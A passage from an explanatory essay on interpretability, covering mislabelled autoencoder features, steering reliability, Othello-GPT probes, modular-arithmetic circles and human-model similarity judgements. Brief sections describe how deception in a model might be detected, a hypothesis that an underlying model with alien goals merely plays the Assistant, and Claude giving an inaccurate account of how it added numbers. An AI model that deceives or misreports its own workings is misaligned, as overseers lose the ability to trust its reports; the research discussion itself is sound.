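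A feature in layer 18 labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. It fired more strongly on sentences more closely related to coffee, though it missed some specialist words such as "ristretto". The model normally continued the opening "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but with the feature turned up, it continued with coffee. Three more abstract features, including one for regret and sadness, also matched their labels.

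The feature in the paper's title is a different one, in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee". It fires on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". Ronge and colleagues gave the model an unfinished sentence about a funeral at which five people "lowered the". The unaltered model wrote about a coffin. When they turned the feature strongly down, the model wrote "casket" instead, so it could still refer to the object but avoided the word "coffin".

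This feature passes a version of both tests if its label is "the letters c-o-f-f". Such a feature isn't especially surprising in layer 29, since the last layers are close to where the model chooses its next token. The human label failed because it was the wrong one, and correcting it requires no new vocabulary.

Other labels failed in different ways:

- A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also fired on "exposure" in a passage about photography. Turning it down suppressed the word there too.
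- A feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone, but did fire on "cup of poison".
- A feature labelled as references to climate change fired on more than 96% of all tokens. Its recall for climate change would be very high, and its precision terrible.

Some labels also suggested distinctions that the features didn't make. Layer 18 had five features with coffee labels, such as "references to cafés and coffee culture" and "references to coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten words or phrases to match each label and measured how strongly every feature responded to every list. If the labels were accurate, each list should have had its largest effect on the feature it was written for. Only two of the five lists did.

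Steering could be erratic as well. Given the opening "My favorite sport is", the model normally chose baseball. Turning up a tennis feature a little made it choose soccer, and it chose tennis only when the feature was turned up further.

Ronge and colleagues chose their examples by hand and say that they lacked the resources for a representative sample, so nobody can use their results to estimate what share of labels are wrong. Anthropic's largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and a larger set might separate things that a smaller one lumps together. The study also leaves open whether autoencoder features are the right units to label. It does show that a clear label doesn't guarantee that a feature will behave as the label suggests, even for a concept as simple as coffee.

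### Testing labels automatically

A standard way to score an automatic label is to have a language model use it to predict how strongly the feature will activate on new texts. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

Testing a label on texts is much better than judging it by eye, but the result depends on the texts. Suppose a feature fires on "coff", and the test texts contain "coffee" 990 times and "coffin" ten times. The label "coffee" would be wrong for only 1% of the feature's firings on those words, so it would score well. To tell the two labels apart, a researcher has to first think of "coff" as a possible label and then look for texts on which the labels disagree, and ordinary text contains few of them.

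The score also covers only the first of Freiesleben's conditions. Ronge and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's own experiments, a feature's activation was a poor guide to how much the output changed when researchers switched the feature off. They also cite a later Anthropic study of 29 features, which found that features with labels related to discrimination could affect discrimination in the output, but not consistently in one direction, so the labels were not a reliable guide to the features' effects.

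They conclude that interpretability researchers should care less about what a feature represents and more about what happens when someone changes it, much as regulators approve drugs based on trials without knowing every molecular pathway. That is sensible for safety work, but researchers who have seen how a feature affects fifty prompts still need a good description of it to predict how it will affect a new one.

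Directions that researchers build from human labels can also fail to play the functional role the label suggests. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of two-choice questions about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants. For each behaviour, he compared the activations for answers that showed it with those for answers that didn't, and used the difference to steer a version of Llama 2. This kind of steering works on average for many behaviours, but on individual questions it can have no effect or the opposite of the intended effect.

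Braun found that steering was more reliable when the differences from individual examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of activations were well separated. He concludes that one straight direction is a poor approximation for some behaviours. Another possible explanation is that the human word groups together several things that the model handles separately. We can't tell from failed steering alone which explanation is right.

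### Words from psychology

"Coffee" is an easy word to test because people agree on what counts as coffee. Words such as "deception", "belief" and "fear" are harder because people who apply them expect other things to be true as well. Drew McDermott's 1976 warning about names like UNDERSTAND matters most for these words. One way to apply it is to replace a feature's psychological name with his neutral label G0034 and see which conclusions the experiments still support.

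The word "refusal" fits fairly well. Pierucci and colleagues describe work in which researchers substantially reduced a model's refusals by removing a direction and increased them by adding it. If we give that direction a neutral name, G0034, the finding is that G0034 makes the model more likely to refuse. Calling it the "refusal direction" adds little to that claim, because "refusal" mainly describes something the model does.

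Researchers who call a feature "deception" claim much more than they would with a neutral name. A person who deceives you says something they think is false, and says it to make you believe it. Suppose a feature fires on stories about liars, and turning it up makes a model say more false things. This wouldn't establish deception, because the model may have been making mistakes or writing fiction. To justify the word, researchers would need to show that the model gives the right answer when nothing is at stake, and the false one when misleading the listener would serve some goal. They would also need to show that the feature contributes to this pattern.

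Evidence that a model believes something would have to include consistent answers, suitable actions and revision in response to new information. If Maria believes that the shop is closed, for example, she'll say so however you phrase the question, she won't walk there to buy milk, and she'll change her mind if she sees customers coming out. Researchers have found directions that separate true statements from false ones, and Braun lists truthfulness among the concepts that researchers have used to change a model's output. This is evidence that the model represents a difference between the two kinds of statement. It doesn't yet show that the model *believes* the true ones, since such a direction could instead track what most writers would say.

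A feature in a language model can fit the label "the concept of fear" even if the model is never afraid. A novelist needs the concept of fear to write about a frightened child, but doesn't have to be frightened while writing. A model trained on novels and conversations also has reason to represent fear, because frightened people say different things from calm ones.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found such representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also steered the model along these directions and examined how its behaviour changed. So there is evidence on both of Freiesleben's conditions, and the emotion words are more than labels for a topic. But in people, fear also involves a racing heart and, as far as anyone knows, an unpleasant feeling, and steering experiments on text can't show that a model has either.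 *How emotions affect LLMs*, a commentary from Stanford's Luo Lab, describes monitoring and adjusting these states as promising, but calls it debatable whether they can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

Other researchers have started to test whether emotion directions carry over between text and pictures. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses pictures from six emotion categories and a neutral one. The researchers steer each model with directions derived from images, then with directions derived from text and directions from other models. This is a good way to catch an emotional version of the coffin problem, because a direction that only tracked the word "fear" should have no particular effect on how a model classifies a picture.

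### Why human terms might partly carry over

McDermott's warning may apply less to language models than it did to the programs of 1976. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. Later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users are in effect talking to that character. If so, reasoning about the Assistant in human psychological terms should often give the right answer, and Marks and colleagues recommend it.

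The difference from 1976 is that the resemblance now comes from training. A programmer who called a routine UNDERSTAND added only a name. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of writing by and about people, and it would predict that writing badly if it had learned nothing about how fear or dishonesty shapes what people say. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) gives much the same explanation for the emotion findings. Training pushes a model to act like a human-like character, so it may be natural for the model to develop internal machinery that imitates parts of human psychology.

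This argument best supports the implications of a psychological word that show up in writing. Frightened characters hesitate, plead and look for a way out, and a model can learn all of this from text. The argument gives no similar reason to expect the model to have a racing heart or to feel afraid.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary of the proposal, mentions that Claude told Anthropic employees it would deliver snacks in person, "wearing a navy blue blazer ...". Thinking of Claude as a human character helps explain why it said this, but the statement was false, since Claude has no body. A human description can therefore accurately predict what a model will say and still be untrue of the model.

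*The persona selection model*, a forum version of the post, also expresses uncertainty about how much of an assistant's behaviour the proposal explains. The main alternative discussed there is the "Shoggoth" view, named after a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. On this view, the underlying model is an agent in its own right that merely plays the Assistant, and its psychology might be nothing like a person's. "Fear" could then describe the character accurately but be useless for describing the underlying model.

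The emotion study fits the persona selection model well but doesn't prove it. Lindsey and Olah co-wrote both papers, so the two are not independent. A model with its own alien goals would also need to represent human emotions to play a human-like character. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to find behaviour that makes sense for the underlying model but not for any character it might be simulating.

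## When a poor description is mistaken for an unfamiliar concept

Researchers who can't find a human word for an internal state may have tried the wrong words. In one well-documented case, a network that plays Othello seemed to represent the board in a strangely complicated way until researchers changed two of the labels they used to describe the board.

### Black and white, mine and yours

Two people play Othello on an 8×8 board with discs that are black on one side and white on the other. A player places a disc to trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's own, then flips the trapped discs. A single move can flip discs far across the board, so it's fairly hard to work out the position from a list of moves.

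In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer to predict the next move in 20 million Othello games of random legal play. Its input was only lists of moves, with no information about the board or the colours of the discs. Training reduced the share of its top predictions that were illegal moves from 93.29% to 0.01%. When they retrained the network without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, it predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so it can't simply have memorised games.

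They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which can only weigh the numbers in an activation and add them up, misclassified at least 20% of squares in every layer. That was only slightly better than linear probes on an untrained network, which misclassified at least 27%. Nonlinear probes, which are small neural networks, misclassified only 1.7% of squares in the best layer.

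The network also used this information. Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. On average, the adjustment cut the number of mistakes per position from 2.68 to 0.12. It worked even for positions that can't occur in a legal game. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represented the board in a form that appeared "nonlinear in an essential way".

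Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same network and changed the labels. Their probes had to say whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"):

| What the probe had to tell apart | Type of probe | Accuracy in the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 75.0% |
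| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 98.7% |
| Mine, yours, empty | Linear | 99.6% |

Interventions also became simpler. Adding the "mine" direction to the activations was enough to change who owned a disc, and the network then made 0.10 mistakes per position, about as few as with the more elaborate method.

In hindsight, the new labels make sense. The network has to predict moves for both sides under the same rules, so what matters is whose disc it is. "Mine" is slightly misleading, since the network doesn't own discs or take a side. "Belongs to the player about to move" is more accurate and is also ordinary English.

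### Why linear probes could not find colour

Let o be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc is then o × t, where +1 means black and −1 means white:

| About to move | Disc belongs to | o | t | o × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Player about to move | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
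| Black | Opponent | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Player about to move | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
| White | Opponent | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose that the activations contain o and t. A linear probe calculates w₁o + w₂t + b, with weights that it learns, and answers "black" if the result is positive. To get both black cases right, it needs

w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0.

Adding these gives 2b > 0. To get both white cases right, it needs

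−w₁ + w₂ + b < 0 and w₁ − w₂ + b < 0,

which add up to 2b < 0. No number b is both positive and negative, so the probe must get at least one case wrong. It can get three right, for example by answering "black" only if o + t − 1 > 0.

The real probes classified fewer than three out of four discs correctly. In the data that Li and colleagues used, about 53% of squares were empty, and Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe can recognise empty squares almost perfectly. If the probe got all of those right, its best overall accuracy of 79.6% means it was right on about (79.6 − 53)/47, or 57%, of the discs, which is close to chance. Training penalises a probe for being confidently wrong, and when the four cases are equally common, the safest choice is to ignore both numbers and give even odds.

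A nonlinear probe can multiply o by t, so the probes that did well were probably computing the colour themselves from two things that the network represented separately. In general, the more a probe can compute, the weaker its success is as evidence of how the network stores information.

The original labels were correct in that the activations contained the colour of every disc, and changing it had the expected effect. The mistake was to infer from a human choice of label that the network's representation was complicated. Nanda and colleagues describe this as the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravity, with a neuron that represents the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, even though the neuron linearly represents squared distance, which is the quantity the force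 depends on.

The new description isn't complete either. If the network worked out the board first and then used it to find the legal moves, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about the middle of the game, the order is sometimes reversed, and this becomes more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves once few squares are empty. The board still matters at that stage, because changing the network's representation of it changes the predicted moves as expected.

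They also unexpectedly found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. It was still easy to describe, because flipping is part of the game. One good description had made it easier to find others, and *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) later used probes for ownership, flips and newly played squares to check whether simple rules capture what individual neurons do.

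### Addition on a circle

Everyday words were enough to fix the description of the Othello network. For arithmetic, the better description came from mathematics.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition, the count returns to 0 when it reaches 113, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network was trained on 30% of all possible pairs. It soon memorised these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it became almost perfect on the rest too.

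Suppose that one component of this network follows the wave cos(2π × 42n/113), which has one of the frequencies that the network uses. A Fourier transform, the standard method for splitting a pattern into waves, would describe the component as a single frequency. A researcher who instead tried to label it by listing the numbers that activate it most would get 0, then 35 and 78, then 43 and 70. Nobody would guess a label from that list, so the component would look like a good candidate for a concept that people lack.

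Once they looked at waves, Nanda and colleagues could work out the whole algorithm. The network places each number n on a circle by storing cos(wn) and sin(wn), where w = 2πk/113 and k sets how many times the numbers go round. It then combines the two inputs using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score based on cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is correct.

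An ordinary 12-hour clock shows how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The cosine and sine are 0 and −1 for 9, and −0.87 and 0.5 for 5. The identities give

- cosine of the sum: 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5
- sine of the sum: (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87

The angle with that cosine and sine is 60°, or 2 o'clock, which is indeed five hours after 9 o'clock.

With 113 numbers on one circle, neighbours are close together. If the network used only k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the next number would score 0.998. The network instead uses five main frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next number about −2, so the two would be much easier to tell apart.

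Experiments on the output scores add to the evidence from the resemblance to waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the network perform considerably worse, while removing everything except the five made it perform slightly better. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar use of the trigonometric identities in a network that does modular addition with images.

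### Multiplication in the wrong order

The right mathematical tool can give confusing results if researchers apply it to data in the wrong order. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found that networks seemed to use every frequency at once, with none of the neat structure seen in networks that do addition. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that the studies got this result because they listed the numbers in their usual order.

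Multiplication modulo 7 turns into addition if you list the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3. The powers from 3⁰ to 3⁵ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, which covers every number from 1 to 6. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³, multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, because 12 − 7 = 5. A network can therefore solve multiplication modulo 7 with the same circles.

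Nguyen trained a network on multiplication modulo 113, then analysed the same trained network with the numbers in two different orders. None of its 512 MLP neurons was tuned mainly to one frequency when the numbers were in their usual order, but 496 were when the numbers were ordered by their exponents.

This is weaker evidence than Nanda and colleagues had for addition. Nguyen's single-author workshop paper shows a striking pattern but doesn't test it by removing frequencies, and the mechanism appeared in only about 80% of training runs with different random seeds. But the paper does show that data can look like noise because of how a researcher sorted it.

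### How language models add, and how they say they add

Language models also seem to use circles to add, even though they do many other tasks and the networks in these experiments did only one. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They describe the representation of a number as a helix, a shape like a spiral staircase. One part rises steadily with the number, and the others go round circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit, and the one that repeats every 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even.

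To test this, they ran GPT-J on one sum, such as 17 + 25, and saved its activation for the first number. They then ran it on another sum, such as 63 + 25, swapped in a helix approximation of the saved activation, and measured how much the score for 42 rose. Swapping in the full activation raised the score for the first sum's answer by 8.34 on average. The helix raised it by 7.21 and a standard compression method raised it by 6.13, each using nine numbers. A helix fitted to the numbers in a shuffled order had no such effect.

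The helix did worse than the standard compression method on some other tasks (dividing by 5, multiplying by 1.5 and solving x − a = 0), so the models probably represent something about numbers that the helix leaves out. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite Nikankin and colleagues, who argue that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb in particular neurons.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku in terms closer to rules of thumb. It reports that the model adds 36 and 59 along parallel routes. One estimates the size of the answer. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5. When asked how it got 95, however, Claude gave the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry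 the 1 and add the tens.

The likely reason is that Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, but learned to do them by whatever method gave the right answers. Its explanation is therefore a good description of how people add but a poor description of how Claude adds. The better description, that Claude estimates the total and works out the last digit separately, again needs no new concept.

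The circle and the last-digit rules may be more alike than they look. Knowing a number's last digit is the same as knowing where it is on the circle that repeats every 10. A table of last-digit sums needs 55 entries if order doesn't matter, while a rotation covers all of them with one rule. The models may really differ, but each study also used a method built to find the kind of unit it found. Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which is designed to produce a list of separate features, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted circles.

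### Weekdays and the limits of a single direction

The circle of weekdays that Engels and colleagues found is a simple case in which the choice of unit matters. Seven days evenly spaced are about 51.4° apart. Measured along the direction that points to Monday, they score:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

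Thursday and Friday get the same score, as do Tuesday and Sunday. A slightly different direction would separate the days in each pair, but no direction can make every step from one day to the next the same size. The seven steps from Monday back to Monday must add up to zero, so they can be equal only if each is zero. On the circle, each step is the same 51.4° turn.

A researcher who looks for single directions might find seven features and label them "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on. Every label could pass its tests, and the researcher would still have missed the arrangement that makes it easy to work out which day comes two days after Friday.

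Finding a circle doesn't settle which unit a model uses for a given question. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August by turning August into 8, adding 6 to get 14, and turning 14 into February. It does this with the same number circles it uses for ordinary addition, although months form a circle too and it could have gone halfway round that. When the researchers moved the sum along the number circles, the model's answer changed to a different month. But they had to make the circles many times larger than they naturally are, and they call their account "compelling, but incomplete".

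### Features that change with the tool

Someone has to choose how many features a sparse autoencoder can learn, and that choice affects which features it finds. So using one doesn't fully solve the problem of choosing a unit, even though nobody has to decide in advance which features it should learn.

Suppose a language model has a direction for coffee, (1, 0), and another for German, (0, 1), so that a German sentence about coffee produces the activation (1, 1). An autoencoder can rebuild this activation as one unit of a "coffee" feature plus one unit of a "German" feature. Its training penalty for using features, λ times the total amount used, is 2λ. It could also learn a single feature for "coffee in German", (0.71, 0.71), and use 1.41 units of it, which rebuilds the activation equally well for a penalty of only 1.41λ. If the autoencoder has room for another feature, training favours the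 combined one. The "coffee" feature may then stop firing on German sentences about coffee, even though the language model hasn't changed.

Something like this happens in practice. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) found that features in large autoencoders can often be split into features from smaller ones. For example, a feature for "Einstein" broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

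The features an autoencoder learns depend even on the random numbers it starts from. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features each on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their features. Other types of autoencoder were more consistent, but Barez and colleagues list splitting and instability across seeds among the method's known failure modes.

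Naming features is difficult because a feature may disappear when a researcher retrains the autoencoder. A word coined for such a feature may still describe a real distinction between texts, since German sentences about coffee exist whatever the autoencoder does. But a feature in one autoencoder is not enough to show that the model has that concept. Even a bare label such as "feature 4,071 in layer 12" is useless to other researchers unless they have the same autoencoder.

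Interventions don't automatically solve this problem. Adding 1.41 units of "coffee in German" changes the activation by (1, 1), the same change as adding one unit of "coffee" and one of "German". The two descriptions predict the same output because they describe the same intervention. To find out whether the model treats the combination specially, researchers would also have to add "coffee" and "German" separately and check whether those separate effects account for the effect of adding both.

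Some findings hold up when researchers use different tools. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found that linear probes could decode the Othello board in terms of the current player, even in a network with one layer. A concept that recurs across training runs and methods is a much better candidate for a name than a feature from a single autoencoder.

### How far better descriptions can go

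Each of these successes makes it harder to argue that because we can't interpret something in a machine, the machine has a concept we lack. Before Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg changed the labels, careful researchers with good data could reasonably argue that Othello-GPT's representation was inherently complicated. Before making a similar claim about another network, researchers should at least try different labels, orderings and units.

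Mathematics also lets people describe more features without needing a new concept for each one. Trigonometry was in H long before neural networks existed, if H includes what mathematicians know. Someone who has never studied it would still have to learn it to understand how the modular addition network works. People may therefore have a lot to learn before they understand a better description, even when others already know the concepts it uses.

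But these tasks were unusually easy to redescribe, because researchers knew their structure in advance. Li and colleagues could write a short program that works out the correct board after any list of moves, so they could score any proposed description of a square. Mathematicians already knew that modular addition is rotation and that exponents turn multiplication into addition. Researchers have no program that measures how tactful an email is or how convincing a legal argument is, and no theorem about what to look for inside a model that judges these things. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task". Nanda, Chan and colleagues say that analyzing even their small network took a great deal of manual work.

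People hear mostly about the successful cases, because researchers publish when they find circles in a network but usually don't when they spend six months looking at a feature without understanding it. We therefore can't tell from these examples how many puzzling features have a simple description that nobody has found yet. Some may have none, so we shouldn't assume that every failure is the researcher's fault. For messier concepts, it is more practical to compare how models and people group the same things, which doesn't require a formula for the right answer.

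## Whether models group things as people do

Most people can pick the odd one out from a lizard, a fern and a dog, even though nobody has a formula for how similar a lizard is to a fern. Researchers can give a model the same task and compare its answers with people's. Widespread agreement would be some evidence that the model groups things much as people do, and that human words could therefore describe what it has learned.

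### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Each choice is also a judgement that the remaining two belong together. The similarity of two objects is the share of trials in which participants keep them together, averaged over many third objects.

The third object can make a big difference. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk. Beside a table they go together as food, but beside wine, milk has a closer partner. Suppose that ten people judge every triplet of these four objects, with these invented results:

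| Objects shown | Remove tomato | Remove milk | Remove wine | Remove table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato, milk, table | 1 | 0 | – | 9 |
| Tomato, milk, wine | 8 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Tomato, wine, table | 2 | – | 1 | 7 |
| Milk, wine, table | – | 1 | 0 | 9 |

Milk and wine appear together in two triplets, which gives people 20 chances to keep them together. Eight people remove the tomato from one triplet and nine remove the table from the other, so the similarity is 17/20 = 0.85. The similarity of tomato and milk is (9 + 1)/20 = 0.5. This average hides the effect of context, since nine people keep tomato and milk together when the third item is the table, but only one does when it is the wine.

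Most of the large studies use THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects. These objects form about 1.06 billion triplets, and the public dataset has 4.7 million human choices, enough for only 0.44% of them. To fill the gaps, researchers give each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative, and adjust the numbers until they predict the choices people made. If x_i is the list for object i, the predicted probability that i and j stay together when k is the third object is

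exp(x_i·x_j) / [exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k)]

where x_i·x_j means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. Researchers call each position in the list a dimension and label it by looking at the objects that score highest on it. One human dimension is high for animals, for example, and another is high for red things. These dimensions summarise choices. They may or may not correspond to features in a network's activations.

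People often disagree about the odd one out, so no method can predict every choice. The highest possible accuracy on THINGS is about 67%, while random guessing would be right 33% of the time.

Researchers can get a model's choice by asking it in words, if it can process language, or by computing the dot product x_i·x_j of its activations for each pair of objects and keeping the pair with the highest value. The remaining object is then the model's choice. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) uses the second method and measures how often that object is the one people picked.

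### Broad categories and fine distinctions

A model may agree with people about some kinds of triplet and not others. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, collected choices from 473 people on three kinds of image triplet. Some compared broadly different categories, some turned on subtle differences within a category, and some tested where one category ends and another begins. They then compared the majority's choices with those of several vision models, before and after retraining the models to imitate people:

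| Kind of triplet | Models before retraining | Models after retraining | One person against the majority of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Differences within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Category boundaries | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

Before retraining, the models did well at category boundaries and badly at broad categories, where the worst of them barely beat guessing. A network can apparently tell lizards from ferns well without treating a lizard as more like a dog than like a fern. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which handle text as well as images, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

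In one image classifier, lizards were close to some plants and fruits because the pictures had similar textures, colours or backgrounds. That doesn't mean the classifier had no concept of an animal. Take an invented network with two numbers in its activations, one for green, leafy texture and one for being an animal. A lizard produces (3, 1), a fern (3, 0) and a dog (0, 2). The results for the three pairs are:

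- lizard and fern: 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9
- lizard and dog: 3 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2
- fern and dog: 3 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0

The dog is the odd one out. Multiplying every animal number by 4 changes the lizard to (3, 4) and the dog to (0, 8). The lizard and the dog then score 32, while the lizard and the fern still score 9, so the fern becomes the odd one out. The network already represented the difference between animals and plants before this change, but gave it too little weight to affect the choice.

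The retraining began with a similar adjustment. Muttenthaler and colleagues looked for a linear transformation of a large vision model's activations that made its choices more like people's. The adjusted model matched 61.7% of human choices on THINGS, not far below the ceiling. A linear transformation can only rescale and mix the numbers already in an activation, so the original model must have contained most of the information it needed to group things as people do. The researchers then used the adjusted model to label a large set of new triplets, and trained other models on those labels. After this training, the classifier that had put lizards near plants put them closer to other animals.

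On broad categories, the retrained models agreed with the majority more often than individual people did. Everyone has a few unusual opinions, which a model that has learned the usual answer doesn't share, so this higher agreement doesn't make the models better than people at judging similarity.

Retraining also helped with ordinary tasks. In 32 of 40 comparisons, the retrained models were better at learning new classes of image from one labelled example each. Researchers may therefore be able to close some of the gap between M and H by changing the machine instead of the vocabulary. This doesn't help someone who needs to understand the original model. Muttenthaler and colleagues also caution that human judgements contain mistakes and may vary across cultures, so perfect agreement may not be desirable.

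### The same choice for different reasons

A person and a network can pick the same odd one out for different reasons. Given a banana, a lemon and a fire engine, both might remove the fire engine, the person because the other two are fruit and the network because they are yellow. A researcher could test which property each one uses with a banana, a cherry and a yellow taxi. Grouping by fruit would now leave out the taxi, while grouping by colour would leave out the cherry.

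In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences by comparing the 4.7 million human choices with 20 million calculated from the activations of VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. From these choices they derived 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The human and network similarity scores correlated at 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relationship.

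Raters judged whether each dimension was mainly visual, such as "round", or mainly semantic, such as "food", without knowing which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were semantic, while the network's were more often visual or a mix of both. Four other networks also relied more on visual properties than people did, although the difference was smaller for CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions.

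To find which dimensions drove each choice, Mahner and colleagues removed one dimension at a time and measured how much the predicted choice changed. In a sizable fraction of triplets, people and VGG-16 picked the same object because of very different dimensions. So even perfect agreement on a set of triplets wouldn't show that a human label fits what the network uses, unless the set included triplets like the banana, the cherry and the taxi, where different dimensions lead to different choices.

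One of the network's dimensions looked like a good match for "animal". Mahner and colleagues checked the network's dimensions in several standard ways, for example by generating images that scored as high as possible on each one, and the results generally agreed with the labels. They then compared the animal dimension directly with the human one and found that some animals scored very low for the network, while cages and mesh scored high. As with the coffee feature that fires on "coffin", the label fits only some cases. If the cages score high because they often appear in photographs of animals, "animals and their surroundings" would be a better label.

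### What a model chooses and what its activations contain

VGG-16 can't answer questions, so the researchers had to calculate its choices. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, instead asked two models for their answers to the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 saw photographs, while GPT-3.5 read the names and descriptions of the objects. Du and colleagues derived 66 dimensions for each model and compared them with 66 human ones:

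| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects that the dimensions put in the right category | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that a single label clearly explains | 60 of 66 | 57 of 66 | 62 of 66 |

There were 18 categories, and guessing would have been right about 10% of the time. These models therefore came close to people on broad categories, which suggests that the vision models' poor results don't apply to every kind of network or every test.

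The dimensions that only the models had are the closest thing in this study to M−H. They include vegetables, headwear, livestock, and frozen treats and drinks. People have these concepts too, but Du and colleagues suggest that they simply treat vegetables as a kind of food in this task. The dimensions that only people had include white, red, black and tubular. GPT-3.5 never saw the objects, which probably explains why its judgements depended little on their colours.

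The number of shared dimensions depends on how strong a correlation counts as a match. Du and colleagues counted 38 of the 66 as shared by people and both models, but they accepted correlations as low as just over 0.2. With a threshold of 0.4, 31 of GPT-3.5's dimensions and 42 of Gemini's matched a human one.

GPT-3.5 and Gemini are closed models, so Du and colleagues could see only their answers. They used two open models to check whether answers are a good guide to activations. For 48 objects, they calculated one set of similarity scores from each model's choices and another from its activations. The two sets had a correlation of 0.55 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 for Qwen2-VL 7B, which also processes images. Qwen's choices had a correlation of 0.70 with people's, while the correlation for its activations was only 0.42, so judging Qwen by its answers alone would overstate how human-like its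 activations were.

Part of the difference may arise because the researchers took Qwen's activations from the last layer of the part that processes images. The language part, which produces the answer, may reorganise them considerably. A language model has also been trained on a lot of text about which things people group together, so it may be able to give the usual human answer even if it doesn't group things that way in other tasks. A model's choices are good evidence about how it handles this task, but researchers have to study its activations to find out what they represent.

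### Typical and untypical members

Two people can agree about which animals are birds and still disagree about how good an example of a bird a penguin is. Psychologists call how well an item represents its category its typicality. In the 1970s, Eleanor Rosch and others asked people to rate the typicality of different items. People rated an orange, for example, as a more typical fruit than a squash.

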